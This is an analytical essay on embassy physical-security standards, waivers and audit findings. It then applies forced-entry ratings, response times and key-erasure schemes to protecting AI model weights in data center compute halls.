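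Someone who read only the board reports would therefore underestimate how often barriers work. In its reply to GAO's 2008 report, the State Department wrote that security upgrades since 1998 had prevented or limited deaths, injuries and damage in attacks in Pakistan, Uzbekistan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Austria. This is plausible, but the upgrades included walls, gates, barriers and safe areas as well as doors and windows, and the department did not separate their effects.

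These cases are better evidence of what a rating leaves out. Smoke killed people behind a gate that had held, and at Jeddah the attackers came in through an open entrance. Both attacks led to changes that doors rated to resist forced entry for longer could not have replaced.

### Waivers and exceptions

Many US missions occupy buildings that don't meet the current standards. A post in such a building may need a waiver from the 1999 act, an exception from the Overseas Security Policy Board's standards, or both.

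Buildings that the State Department designed or acquired before July 1991 have to meet the standards only as far as is feasible or practicable, and they don't need an exception. Buildings designed or acquired later must meet the standards in full or have an exception. An older leased building can come under the stricter rule without any physical change, because it counts as newly acquired when the post signs a new lease, according to the department's Office of Inspector General.

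Suppose a post leases an office built in 1985 whose walls can't carry the heavy windows that the standards require. The post needs no exception under the old lease, but has to request one when it renews. The request must name the standard, justify the exception and propose mitigations (substitute measures that reduce the risk), such as moving staff away from the weaker windows. The post's emergency committee and the chief of mission have to agree before the request goes to Washington.

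The Assistant Secretary for Diplomatic Security decides on exceptions. Waivers for embassies and consulates need approval from the Under Secretary for Management, or from the Secretary of State if the post is in a designated high-threat area.

An approved exception records that a senior official knows about a building's deficiency and has accepted the remaining risk. It does not make the building any stronger. A building described as "in compliance" may therefore either meet the standard or have an approved exception to it.

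### How many buildings fall short

GAO visited 11 posts for its 2008 report. All had recent or ongoing security upgrades, but none fully met the standards. Most were in dense city centers without room for a 100-foot setback. Some older buildings could not support forced-entry and ballistic-resistant windows, and some host governments would not allow changes to historic facades. The State Department agreed with the findings.

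Across 47 posts, the upgrades had provided safe areas at 25 and stronger interior walls and doors between visitors and American staff at eight. One compound met most standards after its upgrade, but a separate office close to it had no setback, safe area or blast-resistant walls.

In 2014, GAO inspected 43 facilities at ten posts, and again none met every applicable standard. GAO had chosen dangerous posts with older, acquired or temporary buildings, so the result can't be applied to all US missions. The department itself scored about 400 office compounds and facilities worldwide, and about a quarter scored low for compliance. GAO considered this a rough indication because some of the data were missing or wrong.

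| GAO's 43 facilities | Needed one | Did not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | 13 | 3 |
| Exception | 21 | 18 |

GAO wrote that all 43 facilities needed a waiver, an exception or both, but these counts can account for at most 34 of them. The most likely explanation is that some of the others were old enough not to need an exception. Half of the missing exceptions were for warehouses, and the other half were for embassy and consulate compounds.

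Some offices had more protection than the standards required. At a post with a medium threat of political violence, a US agency had fitted its rented office with doors and a guard booth that had 15-minute forced-entry and ballistic resistance. The standards required these only where the threat was critical, but the agency thought the standards did not address the risks it faced.

This is a reasonable response to an outdated standard, but it depends on the judgment and budget of the staff at each post. GAO found that some updates to the standards had taken more than eight years, and that posts could have trouble justifying funding for measures beyond the written requirements.

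### Records that don't match the buildings

In *Review of Overseas Security Policy Board Exceptions* (2013), Harold Geisel, then the department's deputy inspector general, reported on inspections at 27 posts. About a third of the waiver and exception records at the posts did not match those in Washington. The Bureau of Diplomatic Security had more than 1,000 waivers and exceptions on file, some for buildings that the government no longer leased or that no longer existed.

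The physical conditions were better than these mismatches suggest. Only a few posts had failed to carry out the conditions of their approvals, and most of these failures were minor. Inspectors also found deficiencies for which nobody had requested an exception. The most common was the use of warehouses, which have weaker standards, as offices.

The next year, GAO looked at 32 sets of approved waivers and exceptions and found problems with 15. In eight cases the post had moved into the building before requesting approval, in four it had the wrong approval on file, and in three it had not completed the required mitigations.

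One post had approval for a temporary medical unit in a container with 60-minute forced-entry and ballistic resistance. When GAO visited, the unit had moved to a residential building that met none of the forced-entry and ballistic standards for offices. The approval still described the container, so anyone in Washington who read the file would have thought the medical staff had an hour of protection.

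One post received exceptions when its threat of political violence was low. The threat had since risen to high, but nobody had reconsidered the exceptions.

GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department generally agreed with them. GAO has since closed all 13 as implemented. The department scanned its waivers and exceptions so security officers could find them, set up annual checks of its property data, and defined when a warehouse must meet office standards. It built a website to share the relevant information instead of writing the risk management policy GAO had asked for, and GAO accepted this as meeting the intent.

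### Faster approvals, but no formal check

The State Department OIG reviewed the process again in June 2024 and found that the average approval time had fallen from 416 workdays for requests from 2018 to 66 for requests from 2023. Fifteen of the 20 approved requests from 2023 met the department's targets of 82 workdays for a waiver and 43 for an exception, compared with one of 14 from 2018.

The improvement is probably real, but the averages make it look larger than it is. They include only approved requests, and the inspectors finished their work in March 2024. A request from 2023 that was going to take 416 workdays would still have been pending, so it could not have raised that year's average, while slow requests from 2018 had had time to be approved and counted.

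Approvals are also useful only if the post carries out the mitigations. The department had no formal system for checking this. Its staff knew a mitigation was in place only if the post's security officer reported it or a colleague visited and saw it. Some staff did their own annual reviews with security officers, but a division-wide review had lapsed before the COVID-19 pandemic.

GAO had recommended a process to ensure this. It closed the recommendation after the department created a database of security deficiencies, which became fully functional in July 2017 and was meant to track mitigations. Seven years later, nobody had clear responsibility for verifying the information entered in the database.

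The inspectors also reviewed seven of their inspection reports since 2015 and found at least 14 recommendations about physical deficiencies for which they could not locate an approved exception. Department staff said a post could choose whether to seek an exception if a future upgrade or new building would fix the problem, but the written rules did not allow this choice. The staff's approach saves paperwork when the repair is a few months away, but if the project takes ten years, people could work in the building all that time without anyone having formally accepted the risk.

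The OIG made three recommendations in 2024, and the Bureau of Diplomatic Security agreed to all of them:

| Recommendation | The bureau's response |
|---|---|
| Record enough dates to find where requests get stuck | It had already changed its tracking system |
| Verify that posts carry out every mitigation | It expected to finish by January 1, 2025 |
| Clarify when a post needs an exception | It agreed, but the report gives no date |

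The inspector general classed all three recommendations as "resolved", meaning that the bureau had agreed to act on them. The inspector general would close each one only after receiving evidence that the work was complete.

New buildings would remove many of the deficiencies, but slowly. According to GAO, the department estimated in January 2020 that replacing its remaining 160 or so embassies would cost over $58 billion and take 25 to 30 years. That is more than $360 million per embassy, whereas major security upgrades to existing posts cost $6 million to $10 million on average in 2014. The construction program has received roughly $2 billion a year since 2015. At that rate, it would take 29 years to provide $58 billion, and inflation has reduced what that money buys. Some posts will therefore probably still depend on upgrades and exceptions in the late 2040s.

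## Specifying an AI compute hall in minutes

Many US missions fall short of their security standards, but a planner can look up how many minutes an embassy door should resist forced entry. The main security proposals for AI data centers give no such figure for a compute hall, the room or building that houses the processors used to train or run AI models.

Those proposals mostly aim to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can use the model without the developer's restrictions. The starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which the US research organization RAND (2024) defined five security levels. Each level describes the attackers a system can probably stop and includes the measures of the levels below it.

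| Level | Attackers | Physical protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Whatever the cloud provider's data center offers |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guards, entry for authorized people only, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | At least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints on every path to the machines, and frequent searches for intruders |
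| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Guards and digital systems on every route, so that no one or two people can get in without further approval |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Several armed guards at all times, and nobody works alone |

The two locked entryways at SL3 could each resist forced entry for 15 minutes or for only 30 seconds. RAND suggests searching for intruders every hour, so someone who broke in unnoticed just after a search could have most of an hour inside.

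From SL3 upward, RAND also wants testers to try to get into the building. Unlike in a forced-entry test, they look for any way past the guards and procedures. They produce a list of flaws to fix, but a builder needs a resistance time to specify in an order.

RAND described its levels as rough benchmarks rather than a standard, so it had no particular reason to include forced-entry resistance times in minutes. But a company that wants to build to one of these levels has to get those times from another source.

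### Proposals since 2024

The most detailed later proposal comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach the highest level by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, starts from the US rules for SCIFs, the rooms where government agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and openings for air, power and fire suppression may not break it. Every entrance has two interlocking doors.

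The draft's two figures in minutes are both response times. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is in "open storage", meaning outside a locked container, and within 15 minutes if it is in an approved container. A running compute hall seems closer to open storage, because the processors are using the weights.

A planner could calculate a delay from these figures. Under DoD's strictest rule, the barriers must hold for 25 percent longer than the longest response time, which gives 6¼ minutes for open storage and 18¾ for closed. The next ratings up on the LPS 1175 scale are 10 and 20 minutes. Thiergart and colleagues don't calculate a delay. For construction details, they refer readers to the intelligence agencies' specifications.

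Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a company should isolate its weights by rack, by room or by building. Until someone decides that, nobody can say which walls need a rating. They also ask whether certification by the company's own security chief, as in the draft, means as much as government accreditation.

Government guidance does not yet cover the walls of AI data centers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, responds to a call in the US government's AI Action Plan for standards for high-security AI data centers. It covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, and the power and cooling systems to a separate initiative, which would be a natural place for forced-entry ratings.

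The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most commonly used security standards were not designed for AI training.

In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed SL5 facilities that companies could build today with proven technology. These facilities would only run trained models, and their operators would have to accept fixed software, few connections and little physical access. Such a building should suit a forced-entry rating better than an ordinary data center would, because its owner would have fewer reasons to alter it.

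AI companies' own commitments were less specific, at least at first. In 2024, RAND noted that policies such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's tied security to a model's risks but had not yet defined concrete security measures. Security executives from both companies contributed to the SL5 draft, but this doesn't mean that either company has promised to follow it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) judged that no company met even SL3, and proposed requiring companies to tell the government how they protect their sites.

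### How a compute hall differs from an embassy

Cooling is the biggest difference. Almost all the electricity that processors use turns into heat, which has to leave the hall. Suppose a hall uses 10 megawatts and blows outside air past its machines, warming the air by 12 °C. Each cubic meter of air carries away about 14,500 joules, so the hall needs about 690 cubic meters of air per second. If the air moves at three meters per second, the hall needs 230 square meters of intake openings and about the same area for exhaust.

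DoD wants designers to keep openings below 96 square inches or put a barrier in them. Dividing 230 square meters into openings of that size would produce about 3,700 of them.

Water carries far more heat than air, so the same hall would need about 240 liters per second if the water warmed by 10 °C. Two supply pipes and two return pipes could carry that flow at two meters per second, each with an opening just under DoD's limit. Designers should therefore choose the cooling system before they set a rating for the walls. Water cooling still depends on equipment outside to release the heat, and that equipment needs its own protection or some spare capacity.

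Data centers also have very long walls. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* lists a site in Kaluga at 1.4 million square feet. A single-story square building of that size would have sides of 360 meters, and a guard moving at four meters per second would take a minute and a half to run from one corner to the next.

Wide buildings often have light roofs, but DoD calls for concrete at its third and fourth threat levels. A 15 cm thick concrete slab over a 6,000-square-meter hall would weigh about 2,200 tonnes, which may be too much for an existing building to support.

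An embassy can manage without a truck entrance to its most secure area, but a compute hall needs an entrance for heavy racks. The designer could put the truck door in a receiving room outside the rated layer, and put a rated door just big enough for one rack between that room and the hall. If the two doors can't open at the same time, the hall is never open to the street during a delivery.

A compute hall has few occupants, so it needs no windows or public counters, and it can have extra locks on its exits whenever no technicians are working there. But nobody is in an empty hall to hear an attack begin, so the site depends more on its sensors.

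The contents of a compute hall change much more often than those of an embassy. New processors may need thicker pipes, heavier racks or more cables, and each new hole in a rated wall could become its weakest element. Built In's *Why Physical Security Gaps Are a Threat to AI* warns that staff and equipment in AI facilities change often, and that interior areas holding the hardware often get less oversight than the perimeter. A builder could install spare rated openings for pipes and cables at the start. The owner should also have the wall inspected after every upgrade, because records can stop matching the building, as has happened at embassies.

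### Four goals, four delays

Embassy doors are meant to keep a crowd from reaching the people inside. Attackers at a compute hall might want to steal hardware, destroy it, tamper with it or copy data, and how long the hall must delay them depends on which they want. Suppose the alarm sounds at the first blow and enough guards arrive within eight minutes.

Thieves have to get in, collect the hardware and leave. If collecting it and leaving takes them six minutes, barriers that hold for slightly more than two minutes give the guards enough time to catch them. The margin is thin because thieves who take less can leave sooner.

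The guards also have to be able to stop attackers. RAND cites a data facility in Chicago where attackers incapacitated the guard and stole server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. The alarm at such a site has to reach someone besides the guard on duty.

Saboteurs can start doing damage as soon as they get in, and they may not care about getting out. The barriers therefore have to hold for the full eight minutes, or ten under DoD's strictest rule.

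Someone who tampers with a machine wants it to leak data later. RAND warns that encryption alone does not protect against this, because an intruder can leave a device that captures the data when an authorized person next uses the machine. The intruder mostly fails if the operator notices the break-in and isolates the machines. Detection therefore matters much more than delay, so a thin wall with an excellent sensor is better than a 60-minute wall without a sensor.

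Delaying an intruder still limits the operator's work afterwards. If one gets into a hall with 2,000 racks and no camera shows where they went, someone has to inspect every rack. At 15 minutes each, that takes 500 hours.

Copying the weights over a network can take much longer than any break-in. At SL4, RAND suggests using hardware to limit the data leaving the protected system to about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, so a full copy would take 20 years. RAND advises companies to assume that attackers need at most a tenth of the data, which reduces this to two years. Such a limit is a delay rating of sorts, and engineers can calculate it without an attack test:

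time to copy = amount of data the attackers need ÷ maximum rate at which data can leave

An attacker inside the hall can avoid the limit by taking the storage drives. If the weights on the drives are encrypted, the attacker also needs the keys, the secret numbers that decrypt the weights. The defender can erase the keys in seconds, long before any guard arrives.

| Attackers' goal | Defender's response | Delay needed after the alarm |
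|---|---|---|
| Carry off hardware | Guards, within 8 minutes | Just over 2 minutes, if collecting the hardware and leaving takes 6 |
| Sabotage | Guards, within 8 minutes | More than 8 minutes |
| Tampering | Isolate and inspect the machines | Little, but detection must be almost certain |
| Copying data | Erase the keys and cut the power | Seconds, or about 2½ minutes if a person checks the alarm first |

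The hall must meet the longest of these times that its owner cares about. Automatic erasure therefore saves money on walls only if the owner accepts the risk of sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues would similarly apply different construction rules depending on whether a company fears only the theft of weights and keys or sabotage as well.

### Erasing keys and cutting power

Erasing the keys protects the stored weights but not a model that is running, because processors have to decrypt the weights to use them. The defender also has to clear the processors' memory. Cutting the power clears most of it, but RAND notes that traces of data can remain for a time, so deliberate erasure is safer. The SL5 draft calls for tamper protection on the processors, which may include erasing their data when they detect an attack.

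Suppose the alarm takes 10 seconds to reach an operator, who spends two minutes checking the cameras and then starts an erasure that takes 20 seconds. The barriers have to hold for two and a half minutes, a quarter of what the hall needs against sabotage. If they couldn't hold long enough for the operator's check, the system would have to start the erasure at the first signal, even if it was a false alarm.

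If the hall needs three hours to restart after a power cut, it would lose 12.5 percent of its computing time to one false alarm a day, but only 0.4 percent to one a month. A training run would also lose any work done since it was last saved.

A mistaken erasure can be much worse. At SL5, RAND wants companies to have no way of recovering a lost key, so anything encrypted with that key would be permanently lost. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. If one false alarm every ten years forced a company to replace a $200 million model, the average cost would be $20 million a year.

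A staged response reduces this risk. An alarm on the hall's outer wall could stop outgoing data and alert the guards and the operator, steps that are easy to reverse. The system would erase the keys without waiting for the operator only if an alarm on an inner barrier also went off during the alert.

Suppose the outer sensors give one false alarm a day, each followed by a ten-minute alert, and the inner sensors give one a month. The site is on alert 0.7 percent of the time. If the two kinds of false alarm are independent, they will coincide about once in 12 years. But an electrical fault or an earthquake could set off both sets of sensors at once, so the true rate would probably be higher.

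An automatic power cut also makes sabotage easier, because someone who only wanted to shut down the hall could set off the alarm and leave. This is another reason to make the first stage something the operator can undo in a minute.

### Rating the whole hall or a small inner room

A hall 120 meters long, 50 meters wide and 8 meters high has about 14,700 square meters of walls, floor and roof. A room for keys and stored weights that is 8 meters long, 6 meters wide and 3 meters high has 180 square meters, about one-eightieth as much.

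If a higher rating added $1,000 per square meter, it would add $14.7 million to the cost of the hall and $180,000 to the cost of the room. If the hall contains $2 billion worth of processors, $14.7 million is less than 1 percent of their price. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for additional spending in roughly that proportion, with $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses by 2030 alongside at least $500 billion for computing capacity. Cost is therefore probably a smaller obstacle to rating the whole hall than the cooling, the roof and the constant changes.

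The small room avoids nearly all of those problems because it needs little cooling and no truck door, and people rarely have to enter it. Its owner can also choose from established designs, since DoD has separate guidance for secure rooms, vaults, modular vaults and the storage of communications-security material.

But the room protects only what stays inside it. To run a model, the company has to load the weights onto processors in the hall, and an attacker who reaches those processors doesn't need to enter the room. The room also doesn't protect the processors themselves, which saboteurs or thieves might target.

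Better processors could make the walls of the hall matter much less against copying. In 2024, RAND recommended developing sealed devices that would store the weights and run the model but never output the weights. Each device would serve as its own inner room. RAND knew of no existing version, and Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial AI processors still had gaps in their protection and that the manufacturers' threat models excluded physical attacks.

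Until then, the better choice depends on how the company uses the site. A small rated room is enough for an unused backup copy. A company that runs its most valuable model in the hall all day should build the hall itself to a rating and add the small room as a second layer of protection for the keys.

### An example specification

The table below is an example for an imaginary site, not a recommendation. The site's owner expects two attackers with professional power tools, and enough guards can reach any part of the site within eight minutes, including the time to assess the alarm.

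| Asset | Threat | Minutes for each element | Test standard | Detection | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors in the hall | Theft or sabotage by two attackers with professional power tools | 10 for every wall, roof, floor, door and opening | LPS 1175 Issue 8.2, rating F10 | Two kinds of sensor on every side | Guards within 8 minutes |
| Cooling and power equipment outside | Sabotage by one attacker with less powerful tools | 10 for fences, gates and enclosures | LPS 1175 Issue 8.2, rating C10 | Sensors and cameras along the fence | Guards within 8 minutes |
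| Keys and stored weights in the inner room | Copying by the same two attackers as in the hall | 10 for every wall, ceiling, floor, door and opening | LPS 1175 Issue 8.2, rating F10 | Sensors on the hall, then on the room | Erasure within 2½ minutes, guards within 8 |
| Any machine that handles the weights | Tampering by an intruder or visitor who wants to go unnoticed | None beyond those above | Attempted entries by a test team, with no fixed time | Entry logs, locked racks, seals and inspections | Isolation before anyone uses the machine again |

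The ten minutes are the eight-minute response time plus 25 percent. To reach the keys, an attacker must get through both the hall and the room, which together resist entry for 20 minutes if the room has its own ceiling.

LPS 1175 suits this owner because its tests include power tools and attacks by two people. An owner who expected a crowd with hand tools would do better with ASTM F3038, and one who feared armed attackers would also need a ballistic rating.

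The hardest item to buy may be an F10 barrier for a large air opening. If no manufacturer sells one, the owner can pay for a test of a new product, switch to water cooling, or accept a lower rating for the whole hall. It is much cheaper to find this out during design.

### Why specify minutes at all?

The main advantage of a rating is that people outside the company can check it. RAND's description of SL4 calls for more guarding than at SL3, and two companies could interpret that very differently in good faith. An F10 door has to meet the same standard at both companies, and a laboratory can test it before the site is built. Certification by an independent laboratory would also partly address the concern about companies certifying themselves.

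A builder can also put the rating in a contract and compare offers from several manufacturers. This matters because walls and roofs are hard to change later, and companies are building quickly. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reports that US operators' spending on physical assets rose 40 percent from 2022 to 2024, and judges that the resulting sites are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers.

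If governments required companies to report their protections, as the 2025 proposal suggests, stating them in minutes would make the reports easier to compare. An official could see that one site has 10 minutes of delay and an 8-minute response, while another has 5 minutes of delay and a 20-minute response.

The argument against a forced-entry rating is that most attackers would never touch the wall. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, and only three could plausibly involve forcing a way into a building: direct physical access, armed break-in and military takeover. A ten-minute wall would make little difference in a military takeover. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

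Some methods are far more common than others, so three out of 38 is not a probability. But RAND also found that only about 12 percent of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches had any physical element, and many of those probably involved no forced entry.

Insiders can walk in with a badge, and the experts RAND consulted generally agreed that they are a significant risk. Hackers may never come near the site. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) also points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on a valuable technique.

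RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Specifying a hall's security in minutes of forced-entry resistance could make that mistake more tempting, because a company can easily show a regulator a thicker door but would find it much harder to show that it vets staff well.

These objections are strongest at the lower security levels, where a hacker or a careless employee is usually an easier way in than the wall. They are weaker at SL5. Once a company has disconnected its network and limited outgoing data so that a copy would take months or years, a ten-minute break-in becomes more attractive to an attacker.

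### Drone attacks on data centers in 2026

Data centers became military targets in 2026, and the best-known attacks came from the air. Iranian drones struck American data centers in the Gulf the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran. More than six months later, MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that damaged Amazon facilities in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, reported that customer data was also permanently lost.

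In October, Ukrainian drones took out three data centers belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* reported that a fire stopped operations at Yandex's Sasovo site. On October 14, drones hit Russia's largest data center, in Kaluga. Tom's Hardware reported that this was the second strike there in two days and that several parts of the site had gone offline. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, called such attacks a new front in war.

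A forced-entry rating would not have helped in any of these strikes. A concrete roof might reduce the damage from a small drone, but the owner would need a blast engineer's analysis to know. The owner might also need air defenses that only a government can provide.

Storing copies far apart is a cheaper way to protect data. Amazon told its Gulf customers to move their data to other regions while it repaired the sites. An AI company could keep a second encrypted copy of its weights in another region, under a different key, so that neither a drone strike nor an accidental erasure would destroy the model. Thieves could then target either site, so the second would need guards, sensors and rated walls as good as those at the first.
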